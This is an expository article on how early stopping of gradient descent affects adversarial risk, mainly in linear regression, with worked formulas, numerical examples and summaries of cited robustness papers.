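# Early stopping of gradient descent as a way to reduce adversarial error

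## What is early stopping, and what does it have to do with adversarial error?

Early stopping means ending the training of a machine-learning model before the training procedure has converged. The procedure is usually gradient descent, which starts from initial weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the error on the training data fastest. The training error keeps falling as training continues, but the error on new data often falls for a while and then rises. Practitioners therefore track the error on examples held out of the training set and keep the weights from around the point where it starts to rise. The idea is older than deep learning. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) trace it to work on inverse problems in applied mathematics in 1974 and to neural-network experiments in 1989.

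Adversarial error is the error a model makes on inputs that someone has altered slightly to make it fail. Early stopping might reduce it because weights that start at zero grow during training, and the larger they are, the further a small change in the input can move the output. Stopping training sooner should therefore make the model less sensitive to such changes. Whether it does, and with what drawbacks, depends on what one measures.

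### Standard risk and adversarial risk

Take a regression problem in which a true function f₀ gives the right answer for every input x. The standard risk (or clean risk) of a predictor f is its expected squared error on a fresh, unaltered input:

R_std(f) = E[ (f(x) − f₀(x))² ]

Now let an attacker add to each test input any perturbation δ whose size, in some stated norm, is at most r. The number r is the attack radius. The adversarial risk is the expected error when the attacker always picks the worst δ:

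R_adv(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of (f(x + δ) − f₀(x))² ]

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) defines adversarial risk this way for general predictors, with δ measured by its Euclidean length. The target stays f₀(x), the right answer for the unaltered input, which assumes that the perturbation is too small to change the right answer. The two risks are equal at r = 0, and R_adv is never the smaller one, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged.

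For a linear predictor f(x) = wᵀx, the strongest attack is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the weights are w = (3, −4) and the attack radius is r = 0.1. If r limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation δ, the strongest attack is in the direction of w, with δ = (0.06, −0.08), and it moves the output by 0.5. If the attacker may instead change every coordinate by up to 0.1 (the ℓ∞ norm, common in work on images), the strongest attack is δ = (0.1, −0.1), and it moves the output by 0.7. The shift is r times the Euclidean length of w, 5, in the first case and r times the sum of the absolute values of its entries, 7, in the second. Both are examples of the dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖_dual, which is the furthest that an attack of radius 1 can move the output. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is the sum of absolute values, ℓ1.

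The attacker also chooses the sign of the push, so the shift always adds to the model's existing error. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) proves that a clean error of e at some input becomes a worst-case squared error of exactly (|e| + r‖w‖_dual)². With e = 0.2 in the example above, the squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.49 under the Euclidean attack and to 0.81 under the ℓ∞ attack. Averaged over inputs, the adversarial risk always lies between one and two times R_std + r²‖w‖²_dual, so it depends on both the model's clean error and the size of its weights in the dual norm. For Gaussian inputs, the risk has an exact formula.

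A predictor with low clean risk can have a much higher adversarial risk. Ribeiro and Schön give an example with m features, each only weakly related to the target, where the best predictor puts a weight of 1/√m on each. As m grows, its clean risk of 1/m approaches zero, but the ℓ1 norm of its weights, √m, grows without limit. With 10,000 features, the clean risk is 0.0001. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.001, less than a tenth of the typical size of a feature here, moves the output by 0.1 and raises the risk at least a hundredfold.

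### What gradient descent fits first

Theorists usually replace gradient descent by gradient flow, its limit as the steps become infinitely small. The step count then becomes a continuous time t, roughly the step size multiplied by the number of steps. For linear regression with unlimited data, inputs of mean zero and covariance Σ, and true weights w₀, the flow from zero weights obeys dw/dt = −Σ(w − w₀). Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, work with its solution:

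w(t) = (I − e^(−tΣ)) w₀

At time t, the model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the true weight along each principal direction of the data, where s is the variance of the inputs in that direction. It therefore learns high-variance directions much faster. At t = 3, a direction with s = 1 is 95% learned, while one with s = 0.01 is 3% learned and doesn't reach 95% until t = 300. The same formula holds for a finite training set if we replace Σ with the sample covariance and w₀ with the least-squares solution.

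Each of these fractions only increases, so the Euclidean length of w(t) does too, and the reach of a Euclidean attacker, r‖w(t)‖, grows throughout training. For other attacks, longer training usually means a larger dual norm, but not always. When features are correlated, the ℓ1 norm of the weights can overshoot and then fall slightly as the low-variance directions fill in.

A model with more parameters than training examples can usually interpolate the training data, meaning that it fits every label exactly, including any randomness in the labels. In linear regression, gradient flow started from zero converges to the interpolating weights with the smallest Euclidean norm. Logistic regression, the standard linear method for classification, has no such finite endpoint when a hyperplane can separate the training classes. The weights then grow without bound and only their direction converges,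 as Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) recall in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*.

Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier with no intercept changes none of its decisions, on clean or perturbed inputs. So although growth in the norm of the weights raises adversarial risk measured by squared or logistic loss, only a change in their direction can increase the number of mistakes.

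### Early stopping as a form of ridge regression

Early stopping keeps the weights small, as does ridge regression, a much older statistical method that minimises the training error plus a penalty λ‖w‖². Along a direction of variance s, ridge keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares solution, while gradient flow stopped at time t keeps 1 − e^(−ts). The two fractions are similar when λ = 1/t. For ts = 0.1, ridge keeps 9.1% and the flow keeps 9.5%; for ts = 1, they keep 50% and 63%; for ts = 10, they keep 91% and very nearly 100%.

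Ali and colleagues used this similarity to prove that, at every time t, the risk of the stopped flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t. Risk has two parts, the signal the model has not yet learned (bias) and the noise it has learned (variance). The flow always keeps at least as large a fraction as ridge does, so its bias is no larger. It keeps at most 1.2985 times as much, and variance is proportional to the square of the fraction kept, so its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large.

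The bound holds for any true weights when "risk" means the error in the estimated weights, or in the predictions at the training inputs. Adversarial risk concerns predictions at new inputs, and for those Ali and colleagues could prove the bound only on average over true weights with no preferred direction. In practice the match looks closer than the factor of 1.69. In their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the lowest risk on the flow's path was within 0.4% of the lowest on the ridge path.

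*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under assumptions on how the features are distributed, the error of suitably stopped gradient descent on new inputs is always at most a constant factor worse than ridge's, whereas on some problems even the best-tuned ridge is worse by a power of the sample size. So a guarantee for ridge roughly carries over to early stopping, which may also work where ridge fails.

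The resemblance also holds, more loosely, outside least squares. In their logistic-regression paper, Wu and colleagues prove that for any smooth convex loss, the weights on the two paths differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. For ordinary gradient descent with finite steps, Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, equate T steps of size η with a penalty of about 1/(ηT). A thousand steps of size 0.01 thus act something like a ridge penalty of 0.1.

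The quantity R_std + r²‖w‖²_dual determines adversarial risk to within a factor of two. For a Euclidean attack, it has the same form as the ridge objective, an error plus a multiple of the squared length of the weights. Early stopping limits this length, which is what the attacker exploits. For an ℓ∞ attack, the relevant length is the ℓ1 norm, which neither ridge nor early stopping controls directly, so there is less reason to expect early stopping to help.

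### Noise, and a possible second reason to stop

The textbook reason for stopping early is noise in the labels, which has nothing to do with attackers. In the formula of Ali and colleagues, with noise variance σ² and n examples, label noise adds (σ²/n)(1 − e^(−ts))²/s to the risk at time t along a direction in which the data have variance s. This term rises towards σ²/(ns), so a direction with s = 0.01 eventually adds a hundred times as much as one with s = 1, but it does so late in training. Meanwhile, the contribution from the unlearned signal shrinks like e^(−2ts). The noise term approaches its limit at the slower rate e^(−ts), so towards the end of training it grows faster than the signal term shrinks, and the total risk rises. By this measure of risk, if there is any label noise, stopping at some finite time is better than training to convergence.

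That conclusion doesn't hold for every model and every measure of error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, of which 1,400 were automobiles with random labels. Small and shallow models got worse at cats and dogs as they memorised the automobiles, but the larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after they had fitted every random label. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also prove that in a simpler kind of model, with fixed features, test error is lowest when the model fits the training data exactly, for some choices of features.

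Attacks may be a reason to stop early even when the labels are perfect. In Scetbon and Dohmatob's setting of unlimited data, label noise doesn't affect the learned weights, and the flow converges to the true w₀. The standard risk falls to zero, so stopping early never helps on clean inputs. Under attack, however, the fully trained model has a risk of r²‖w₀‖²_dual, all caused by the attack. The untrained model's weights are all zero, so no attack can change its output, and its adversarial risk is the variance of the correct answers. Once r‖w₀‖_dual exceeds the standard deviation of those answers, the untrained model has lower adversarial risk than the fully trained one. Nobody would deploy the untrained model, but this extreme case shows that minimizing standard risk doesn't necessarily minimize adversarial risk, even without label noise. Finite data can make the problem worse. Hou and colleagues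 prove that an estimator can fit noisy data exactly, have a standard risk that goes to zero as the data grow, and still have infinite adversarial risk.

### Two optimal times and three claims

Let t_std be the training time at which standard risk is lowest, and t_adv the time at which adversarial risk is lowest. Either can be infinite, meaning that the corresponding risk is lowest at convergence; Boncoraglio and Zdeborová use the same convention for their best stopping time. A given training run has one t_std, but its t_adv varies with the attack radius and the norm. Both are oracle quantities, because finding them exactly requires the true distribution of test inputs and a practitioner has only a held-out sample.

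With these symbols it is possible to separate three claims that people easily run together:

- Stopping beats convergence: at some finite t, adversarial risk is lower than at the end of training.
- The adversarial optimum comes first: t_adv < t_std.
- The gain is worth it: the adversarial risk saved by stopping at t_adv rather than t_std justifies the clean accuracy lost.

Suppose standard risk is lowest at t = 100, adversarial risk is lowest at t = 150, and both have risen considerably by the end of training at t = 10,000. The model at t = 100 is much more robust than the final model, but minimizing adversarial risk still means stopping later than clean accuracy suggests. Comparing an early model with the final one does show which risk reaches its minimum first when standard risk is lowest at the very end of training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust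 deep learning*, describe standard risk being lowest at the end as roughly the normal situation for ordinarily trained deep networks.

Whether stopping earlier is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If it lowers error on attacked inputs by four percentage points and raises it on clean inputs by one, it reduces overall error when more than one input in five comes from an attacker.

### Which training, and which search?

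Everything so far concerns standard training, in which the model sees unperturbed inputs and meets the attacker only at test time. Adversarial training is different. It minimises the loss on inputs that an attack has already perturbed:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly for a deep network, so in practice an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it, taking repeated steps that increase the loss and pulling δ back whenever it leaves the allowed radius. Early stopping matters here too. Rice and colleagues trained a network this way on the CIFAR-10 image set and saw its test error under attack reach 43.2% and then climb to 51.4% by the end of training, a pattern they named robust overfitting. This is strong evidence that stopping beats convergence in adversarial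 training. It does not tell us whether t_adv precedes t_std in standard training.

The same stopping rule can be used for both standard and adversarial training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) compares the two on 20 images from the Waterbirds dataset, using an attack that changes the illumination and stopping each run where error under attack on held-out data was lowest. The average error under attack was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after standard training. This is a small sample to generalise from, but it shows that adversarial training does not always give lower error under attack than early-stopped standard training.

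*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) proposes a separate technique with a confusingly similar name, "early-stopped PGD", which ends the attack's search for a perturbation as soon as the current model misclassifies the perturbed input. The model then trains on that milder example instead of the worst one within the radius. This changes the training data and saves computation, but it doesn't determine how long training should run.

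## In linear regression, does adversarial risk reach its minimum before standard risk?

For Euclidean attacks on a linear model with Gaussian inputs, trained from zero weights, adversarial risk reaches its minimum no later than standard risk does. If standard risk is lowest at a finite time, adversarial risk is almost always lowest strictly earlier, however weak the attack. For other kinds of attack, the order can reverse. Even where the order holds, the best model on the gradient-descent path may be far less robust than another linear model that the path never comes near.

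### An exact formula for adversarial risk

Write w₀ for the true weights, w for the trained ones, A² for the standard risk and B for the dual norm of w. At an input x the clean error is e = (w − w₀)ᵀx, and the worst-case squared error, (|e| + rB)², multiplies out to

e² + r²B² + 2rB|e|

It remains to average over inputs. The average of e² is A² by definition. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, then e is Gaussian too, with mean zero and standard deviation A, and the average absolute value of such a variable is cA, where c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. So

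R_adv(w) = A² + r²B² + 2c·r·A·B

Scetbon and Dohmatob prove this formula for every attack norm, and the choice of norm affects it only through B. Because of the last term, the same perturbation increases the risk more when the model is already wrong. When A and rB are equal, this term makes up 44% of the total.

In a follow-up on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, Scetbon and Dohmatob score the model against noisy test labels instead of the true answers. The only change to the formula is that A² becomes A² + σ², where σ² is the variance of the label noise. This doesn't affect the argument about which risk reaches its minimum first.

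### Why the adversarial optimum cannot come later

Scetbon and Dohmatob use the formula to study how robust the models on the gradient-descent path are, but they do not compare the two stopping times. Unless a source is named, the argument and numerical examples below are additions to their results.

If B never falls during training, t_adv cannot be later than t_std. Standard risk is lowest at t_std, so at any later time t, A is at least as large as it was at t_std. B is also at least as large, by assumption. Adversarial risk is a sum of positive multiples of A², B² and AB, so it is at least as high at t as at t_std.

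Euclidean attacks satisfy the assumption. For these attacks, B is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which never decreases under gradient flow from zero weights. Ali and colleagues derive the exact path of the weights, which implies that this holds on any finite training set, however noisy the labels are and whether or not the sample covariance resembles the true one.

The argument depends on the initial weights, because large ones may shrink during training, and then B can fall. With finite steps, the step size must stay below 1/s_max, where s_max is the largest sample variance, or some weights will overshoot their final values and oscillate. The argument also relies on the Gaussian assumption to tie the average of |e| to A. With non-Gaussian inputs, the mean absolute error can fall while the mean squared error rises, and the best stopping time under a Euclidean attack might then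 be slightly later.

When t_std is finite, adversarial risk usually reaches its minimum strictly before standard risk does. At t_std, standard risk is momentarily flat but B is still growing, so adversarial risk is already rising and its minimum must come earlier. The exception is a path that passes exactly through the true weights, where A drops to zero and rises again without flattening out.

A little more algebra shows that a stronger attack never calls for a later stop. Compare an earlier model (A₁, B₁) with a later one (A₂, B₂), where B₂ ≥ B₁. The later model's adversarial risk minus the earlier one's is

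(A₂² − A₁²) + r·[ r(B₂² − B₁²) + 2c(A₂B₂ − A₁B₁) ]

If the later model is also less accurate, it has higher adversarial risk at every radius. If it is more accurate, the first bracket is negative, so the earlier model can have lower adversarial risk only when the square bracket is positive. The square bracket can only grow with r, so if the earlier model has lower adversarial risk at some radius, it also does at every larger one. Therefore, as r rises from zero, t_adv starts at t_std and can only move towards zero.

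### Unlimited data: only a strong enough attack matters

How much earlier t_adv comes depends on the problem. Take the simplest case: unlimited training data, uncorrelated features that all have variance 1, and true weights of length 1. Gradient flow then learns every weight at the same rate, so w(t) = f·w₀ with f = 1 − e^(−t). This gives A = 1 − f and B = f under a Euclidean attack, and

R_adv = (1 − f)² + r²f² + 2c·r·f(1 − f)

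Standard risk keeps falling towards zero, so t_std is infinite. Suppose training stops with a small fraction ε of the weights unlearned. The term r²f² is then lower by about 2r²ε, the cross term is higher by 2crε, and standard risk is higher by only ε², which is negligible. Stopping early therefore lowers adversarial risk only if r exceeds c, which is about 0.80. Below that radius, the fully trained model is both the most robust and the most accurate.

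At r = 1, adversarial risk is lowest at f = 1/2, which the flow reaches at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Adversarial risk is then 0.90, compared with 1 at convergence. This small reduction comes with a larger increase in standard risk, from 0 at convergence to 0.25. If some inputs come from an attacker and the rest are clean, stopping at ln 2 lowers the overall error only when more than 71% of inputs are attacked. When r is at least 1/c ≈ 1.25, adversarial risk is lowest with no training at all.

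The attacker spreads a perturbation of radius 0.80 over all the features, each of which has a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 features, a typical input has length 100, so the perturbation is less than 1% as long as the input. It still has a large effect, moving the output of the true model by 0.80 standard deviations of the right answers.

Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, derived the thresholds for any covariance Σ. With unlimited data and a Euclidean attack, the true weights remain the most robust ones up to

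r₁ = c·‖w₀‖ / √(w₀ᵀΣ⁻¹w₀)

and zero weights are best from a second threshold upwards. The denominator is large when the true weights rely on directions in which the inputs hardly vary. Low-variance directions make the model fragile because each unit of weight there adds as much to the attacker's reach as any other but contributes little to accuracy. With variances of 1 and 0.01 and true weights (1, 1), the threshold is only 0.11. In the equal-variance case their closed formulas give the same 0.80 and 1.25, and the same risks of 0.90 and 0.25 at r = 1.

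### Noisy data: every attack matters

The threshold disappears once the training data are finite and noisy. Keep the equal variances, but let label noise add an error vector of squared length 0.25 to the weights that the flow converges to, at right angles to the true weights. Noise of variance 1 with four examples per feature gives an error of this size on average, if the sample covariance is exactly the identity. Now

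A² = (1 − f)² + 0.25f² and B² = 1.25f²

Standard risk is lowest at f = 0.8, which gradient descent reaches at t_std = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Adversarial risk under an attack of radius 0.5 is lowest earlier, at t_adv ≈ 0.87. An attack of this radius would have been too weak to matter with unlimited data.

| Stopping time | Standard risk | Adversarial risk (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 (t_adv) | 0.26 | 0.63 |
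| 1.61 (t_std) | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Convergence | 0.25 | 1.01 |

Ordinary early stopping, which ignores the attacker, accounts for 0.29 of the 0.38 difference in adversarial risk between the first and last rows. Moving from t_std to t_adv lowers adversarial risk by the other 0.09 but raises standard risk by 0.06, so it reduces overall risk only when more than about 40% of inputs are attacked.

Noise makes the difference because it changes how A behaves near its minimum. With unlimited data, A reaches zero at the true weights, and both A and the cross term grow in proportion to any step away from them. Under a weak attack, the benefit of shorter weights is too small to offset that growth. With noise, A is still well above zero at t_std and is flat there, so stopping slightly earlier barely reduces accuracy but immediately shortens the weights.

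### Unequal variances: two dips, and much larger gains

When all variances are equal, the path is a straight line from zero to the final weights, and adversarial risk dips once along it. In real data, variance differs widely between directions, and the risk can dip twice. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 0.01 and true weights (1, 1), with unlimited data and r = 0.3, gradient flow fits the first weight by about t = 4 but takes hundreds of time units to fit the second. Adversarial risk starts at 1.01, falls to 0.142 near t = 3.5, rises to about 0.144, falls again to 0.138 near t = 36, and then climbs to 0.18 at convergence.

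Adversarial risk is lower at the second minimum than at the first. A practitioner who stopped when adversarial error first rose would train for only a tenth of the time needed to reach the second minimum. Adversarial risk would be only about 3% higher than at the second minimum, but standard risk would be 0.010 instead of 0.005. On a real held-out sample, noise would probably hide a rise this small between the two minima, though the theory doesn't guarantee that such rises are always small.

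The two dips occur because the path runs along one axis and then turns, so it approaches the lowest region twice. The risk function itself has no separate valleys, since Xing and colleagues prove that adversarial risk under Euclidean attacks is convex in the weights. The same holds for any norm, although Scetbon and Dohmatob call the risk non-convex. The worst-case error |e| + rB is convex in the weights, and squaring a non-negative convex function and averaging it keep it convex.

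Slow directions can also make early stopping far more useful. Suppose there are 10,000 uncorrelated features, the k-th with variance 1/k², every true weight is 1, and r = 0.01, which is less than 1% of the length of a typical input. With unlimited data, the fully trained model has an adversarial risk of r² × 10,000 = 1. Near t = 6,000, the flow has learned roughly the first 80 weights. Its adversarial risk is then about 0.029 and its standard risk is 0.008, compared with a variance of 1.64 in the right answers. Stopping there gives a lower average risk than training fully, even if only 1% of inputs are attacked.

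In this example, training fully and then scaling all the weights down by a common factor cannot bring adversarial risk below 1, whatever the factor. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove a general version of this with random true weights and variances that decline as a power of k. As the number of features d grows and r shrinks like 1/√d, the adversarial risk of the best uniformly shrunken model stays bounded away from zero, while that of the best linear model tends to zero. Gradient flow does well here because it shrinks the weights unevenly, leaving out the low-variance directions, which give the attacker the most help relative to the accuracy they add.

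Whether real problems behave this way depends on the true weights. In their follow-up, Scetbon and Dohmatob make the square of the kth true weight decline as k^(−δ). For δ above 1, the length of the weight vector stays bounded as features are added, and against small attacks the true model is within a constant factor of the most robust one, so early stopping can gain little. For δ of 1 or less, robust models exist, but accurate models are vulnerable to attack. In their simulations with 10,000 features, the adversarial risk of ordinary least squares approaches that of the true weights as the training set grows. The true weights' risk is close to the lowest possible for δ above 1 and far above it otherwise.

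### How robust is the best stopped model?

In their main theorem on Euclidean attacks, Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that, with unlimited data, for every attack radius there is a stopping time at which gradient descent's adversarial risk is at most 1.6862 times the lowest that any linear model can achieve.

The proof compares early stopping with ridge regression. Xing and colleagues showed that between the two thresholds the most robust linear model is a ridge solution, (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σw₀, for some λ that depends on r, Σ and w₀. Ali and colleagues' comparison of the two methods implies that gradient flow stopped at t = 1/λ has an A no larger than the ridge solution's and a B at most 1.2985 times as large. The stopped model's adversarial risk at radius r is therefore no higher than the ridge solution's at radius 1.2985r. Increasing the radius by that factor multiplies each term of the formula by at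 most 1.2985² ≈ 1.6862.

Below the lower threshold, the path gets arbitrarily close to the optimum as it converges, and above the upper threshold it starts at the optimum. When the variances are equal, the flow matches the optimum at every radius, because ridge and the flow then both shrink all the weights uniformly. The factor also overstates the gap in the example with two dips, where the best linear model has an adversarial risk of 0.135, only 2% below the 0.138 that the flow attains. The fully trained model has no such guarantee, because above the lower threshold its adversarial risk is at least r²‖w₀‖²/(w₀ᵀΣw₀) times the optimum, and this ratio grows without limit as r does.

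This theorem relies on unlimited data, which make the sample covariance equal to the true one, so the flow and the ridge solution can be compared direction by direction for any true weights. With few, noisy examples, the path leads towards a noisy estimate of w₀, and the factor of 1.6862 no longer holds in general. The ordering argument does cover any finite, noisy training set, but it doesn't show how robust the model at t_adv is.

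Adversarial training can also reach these ridge solutions. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies linear least squares trained on inputs under Euclidean attack, with a fresh Gaussian example at each step. If training converges, it reaches a ridge solution whose penalty the training dynamics determine. In the limit of small step sizes, this solution matches the optimum of Xing and colleagues. In this setting, adversarial training can therefore run to convergence and reach the model that early-stopped standard training only comes close to.

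### When the attack is not Euclidean

Both the order and the guarantee must be checked again for an attack in another norm. Under an ℓ∞ attack, B is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. If the features are exactly uncorrelated in the training sample, each weight moves from zero to its final value without reversing direction, so B never falls and t_adv cannot be later than t_std. If the features are correlated, B can fall, and t_adv can be later than t_std even with only two features.

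Let the inputs have variance 1 along the direction (2, 1) and variance 0.01 along (1, −2), which gives the two features a correlation of 0.97. Assume that the sample covariance equals the true one. The true weights are (0.9, 0.2), but noise in the training labels has shifted the least-squares solution to (1, 0). Gradient flow first fits the high-variance part of the solution, (0.8, 0.4), then moves slowly in a nearly straight line towards (1, 0), passing almost exactly through the true weights at t_std ≈ 69. During this second stage, the ℓ1 norm of the weights falls from a peak of 1.19 to 1.1 at t_std and 1 at convergence. Under an ℓ∞ attack with r = 0.3, adversarial risk is 0.109 at t_std and reaches its minimum of 0.101 only at convergence, so t_adv is infinite.

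The example is contrived, because the noise happens to push the weights towards a sparse vector and the attack is strong, at two thirds of the second feature's standard deviation. But it shows that adversarial risk doesn't always reach its minimum before standard risk in linear regression. Against a Euclidean attack on the same path, adversarial risk would reach its minimum first.

Even when the order holds, the path may contain no good model. Scetbon and Dohmatob show this with a Mahalanobis attack, in which the attacker's budget is an ellipse, so that some features are cheaper to change than others. They take two uncorrelated features of variance 1, unlimited data and true weights (1/√m, 1). The attacker can move the first feature by up to r√m, or the second by up to r/√m, or some combination of the two. At m = 100 and r = 1, that means moving the first feature by 10 or the second by 0.1.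 The true weights are (0.1, 1), and their dual norm is

B = √(100 × 0.1² + 1²/100) ≈ 1.005

Nearly all of this comes from the first weight, which contributes only 1% of the variance of the right answers. Dropping the first feature gives weights of (0, 1), for which A = 0.1, B = 0.1 and the adversarial risk is 0.036. Gradient flow never reaches those weights. Since the variances are equal, it learns both weights at the same relative rate and moves along the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.1, 1). The lowest adversarial risk on that line is 0.91, about 25 times as high. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that, for any fixed radius, this ratio grows without limit as m does.

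B grows throughout this path, so the ordering argument applies, and t_adv is ln 2 while t_std is infinite. Stopping early is the right choice among the models on this path, but it lowers adversarial risk only from 1.01 to 0.91. A model off the path that is nearly as accurate as the fully trained one has an adversarial risk of 0.036.

The ℓ∞ attacks common in work on images can cause the same problem. Scetbon and Dohmatob construct a case with equal variances in which √d of the d true weights are large and the rest small. As d grows, the lowest adversarial risk on the path exceeds the optimum by a factor that grows like (log d)². Their follow-up uses simpler weights, 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/d, to show that the true model can be fragile when robust models exist. Equal variances confine the flow to multiples of the true weights, so it can't reach those robust models either. With a million features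 and r = 0.07, stopping early doesn't help, because adversarial risk is lowest at convergence, where it is about 1.0. Keeping the 40 largest weights and setting the others to zero lowers adversarial risk to 0.19 and raises standard risk to 0.025, on answers with a variance of 1.64, because the small weights make up most of the ℓ1 norm but account for very little of the signal.

Early stopping does better against ℓ∞ attacks when the variances are equal and the true weights all have the same size. There are then no small weights to drop, and Scetbon and Dohmatob's bounds imply that the best stopped model is within 11% of the optimum. How well early stopping does thus depends on how evenly the signal is spread over the features, which a practitioner may not know.

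The norm that training controls is mismatched with the norm that the attacker exploits. The follow-up proves that for any attack norm, minimising A² + r²B² gives a model within a constant factor of the most robust one. The right penalty is on the dual norm, whereas early stopping behaves like a penalty on the Euclidean length. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) similarly finds that the best regulariser for a linear model is often the dual of the attack norm, and that the choice matters more as the attack gets stronger.

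### Changing the path with feature-dependent learning rates

Gradient descent may learn the weights in an order poorly suited to resisting the attack. Scetbon and Dohmatob's variant, GD+, changes that order. It multiplies every input by a fixed invertible matrix M, runs ordinary gradient descent on the transformed inputs, and converts the weights back. When M is diagonal, this amounts to giving each feature its own learning rate.

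For a Mahalanobis attack, some choice of M turns the attacker's ellipse into a sphere. The attack is then Euclidean in the transformed inputs, so the earlier theorem applies. With unlimited data, some model on the new path is therefore within a factor of 1.6862 of the best linear model. The ordering argument also carries over, even with finite data, because the dual norm of the original weights equals the Euclidean length of the transformed weights, which never decreases.

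In the example with m = 100, the transformation divides the first feature by 10 and multiplies the second by 10. The variances become 0.01 and 100, so training learns the second weight 10,000 times as fast as the first. By t = 1, it has learned the second weight completely and only 1% of the first. The weights are then about (0.001, 1), and the adversarial risk is 0.036 instead of 0.91. If GD+ ran to convergence, it would reach the same fragile weights (0.1, 1) as plain gradient descent, so the new learning rates help only with early stopping.

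The guarantee is weaker for norms that no linear transformation can turn into the Euclidean one. Scetbon and Dohmatob's general bound is 1.6862·κ², where κ measures how much the dual norm varies relative to the Euclidean length of the transformed weights. For an ℓ∞ attack with no transformation, κ² equals the number of features, so the bound is useless in high dimensions. They suggest choosing the transformation M to make κ small but note that this is hard for a general norm.

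For uncorrelated features, Scetbon and Dohmatob prove a stronger result. Under any ℓp attack, including ℓ∞, some choice of M and stopping time brings adversarial risk within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum. In the proof, they choose M by starting from a near-optimal model and setting each learning rate so that the path leads to that model. In their illustration with two features, they first found the most robust weights by grid search and then worked out the M that leads there. Someone who already has such a model doesn't need gradient descent, so the result shows that a good path exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. For general norms, they propose a separate two-stage estimator instead.

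A simpler fix may be to change the algorithm's geometry without tuning it to the particular problem. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) finds that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent to withstand ℓ∞ attacks can still generalise badly under them. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, favours solutions with a small ℓ1 norm and can have a much lower error under attack. This result concerns classification and robust training, so it doesn't show that early-stopped coordinate descent would do well in standard regression. But it points to the same mismatch between the norm that gradient descent keeps small and the norm that matters under attack.

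## Why can fitting the training data exactly harm robustness?

Many models that fit noisy labels exactly still predict well on new data, contrary to classical statistics. In some settings, their standard risk tends to zero as the data grow. Statisticians call this benign overfitting, but these models often do badly under adversarial attack. The theorems that explain this failure describe the end of training, so they mainly support the claim that stopping early gives lower adversarial error than training to convergence. High adversarial error at the end of training also shows that adversarial error reaches its minimum before standard error does, but only in noiseless linear regression.

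### Spikes around noisy labels

Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the correct output is always 0, and the training labels contain noise of variance 1. A model can fit these labels exactly by outputting 0 everywhere except in a vanishingly narrow spike at each training input, where it matches the noisy label. A new test input almost never lands on a spike, so the standard risk is zero.

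An attacker who can move the input by 0.005 only needs a training input within that distance. With 10 training examples, there is rarely one that close, and the adversarial risk is about 0.1. With 100 examples, there is one on average, and the risk is about 0.85. With 1,000, there are ten on average, the attacker picks the one that causes the largest error, and the risk is about 3.7. More training data makes this model easier to attack, while its standard risk stays at zero.

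*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) studies classifiers that fit the training data exactly and whose decisions approach the best possible ones as the data grow. It proves that if the labels contain any noise, then in the limit there is a wrongly classified point arbitrarily close to every input. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares this to raisin bread, where the raisins are small basins of error around the noisy examples. As the data grow, these basins appear everywhere, but their total volume shrinks to zero. The paper adds that other mechanisms probably contribute to adversarial examples.

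### Where a linear model stores the noise

A linear model memorises noise by using many low-variance directions. It can't have spikes, because its output changes at the same rate everywhere.

A training set of 100 examples might have one main feature, with variance 1 and true weight 1, and 10,000 minor features, each with variance 0.0001 and irrelevant to the answer. The label noise again has variance 1. Each example's minor features form a vector of length about 1, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. The model can therefore correct its error on one example, while barely changing its output on the others, by adding a multiple of that example's vector to its weights. Correcting all 100 errors this way adds about 100 to the squared length of the weights.

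A fresh input is also nearly perpendicular to all these corrections, so they add only about 0.01 to the standard risk, bringing it to about 0.02. But an attacker can push the input straight along them. At r = 0.1, this push moves the output by about 1, giving an adversarial risk of about 1.2, compared with 0.01 for the true weights.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that this happens quite generally. They show that the squared length of the interpolating weights is at least a constant times nσ²/T, where T is the total variance of the minor directions and σ² is the variance of the label noise. This ratio is 100 in the example. Under the usual conditions for benign overfitting, and as long as σ² is large compared with T/n, the standard risk tends to zero as the data grow while the adversarial risk tends to infinity.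 This holds for a Euclidean attack of any fixed radius, even though the true weights have bounded length. They prove a parallel result for very wide two-layer networks.

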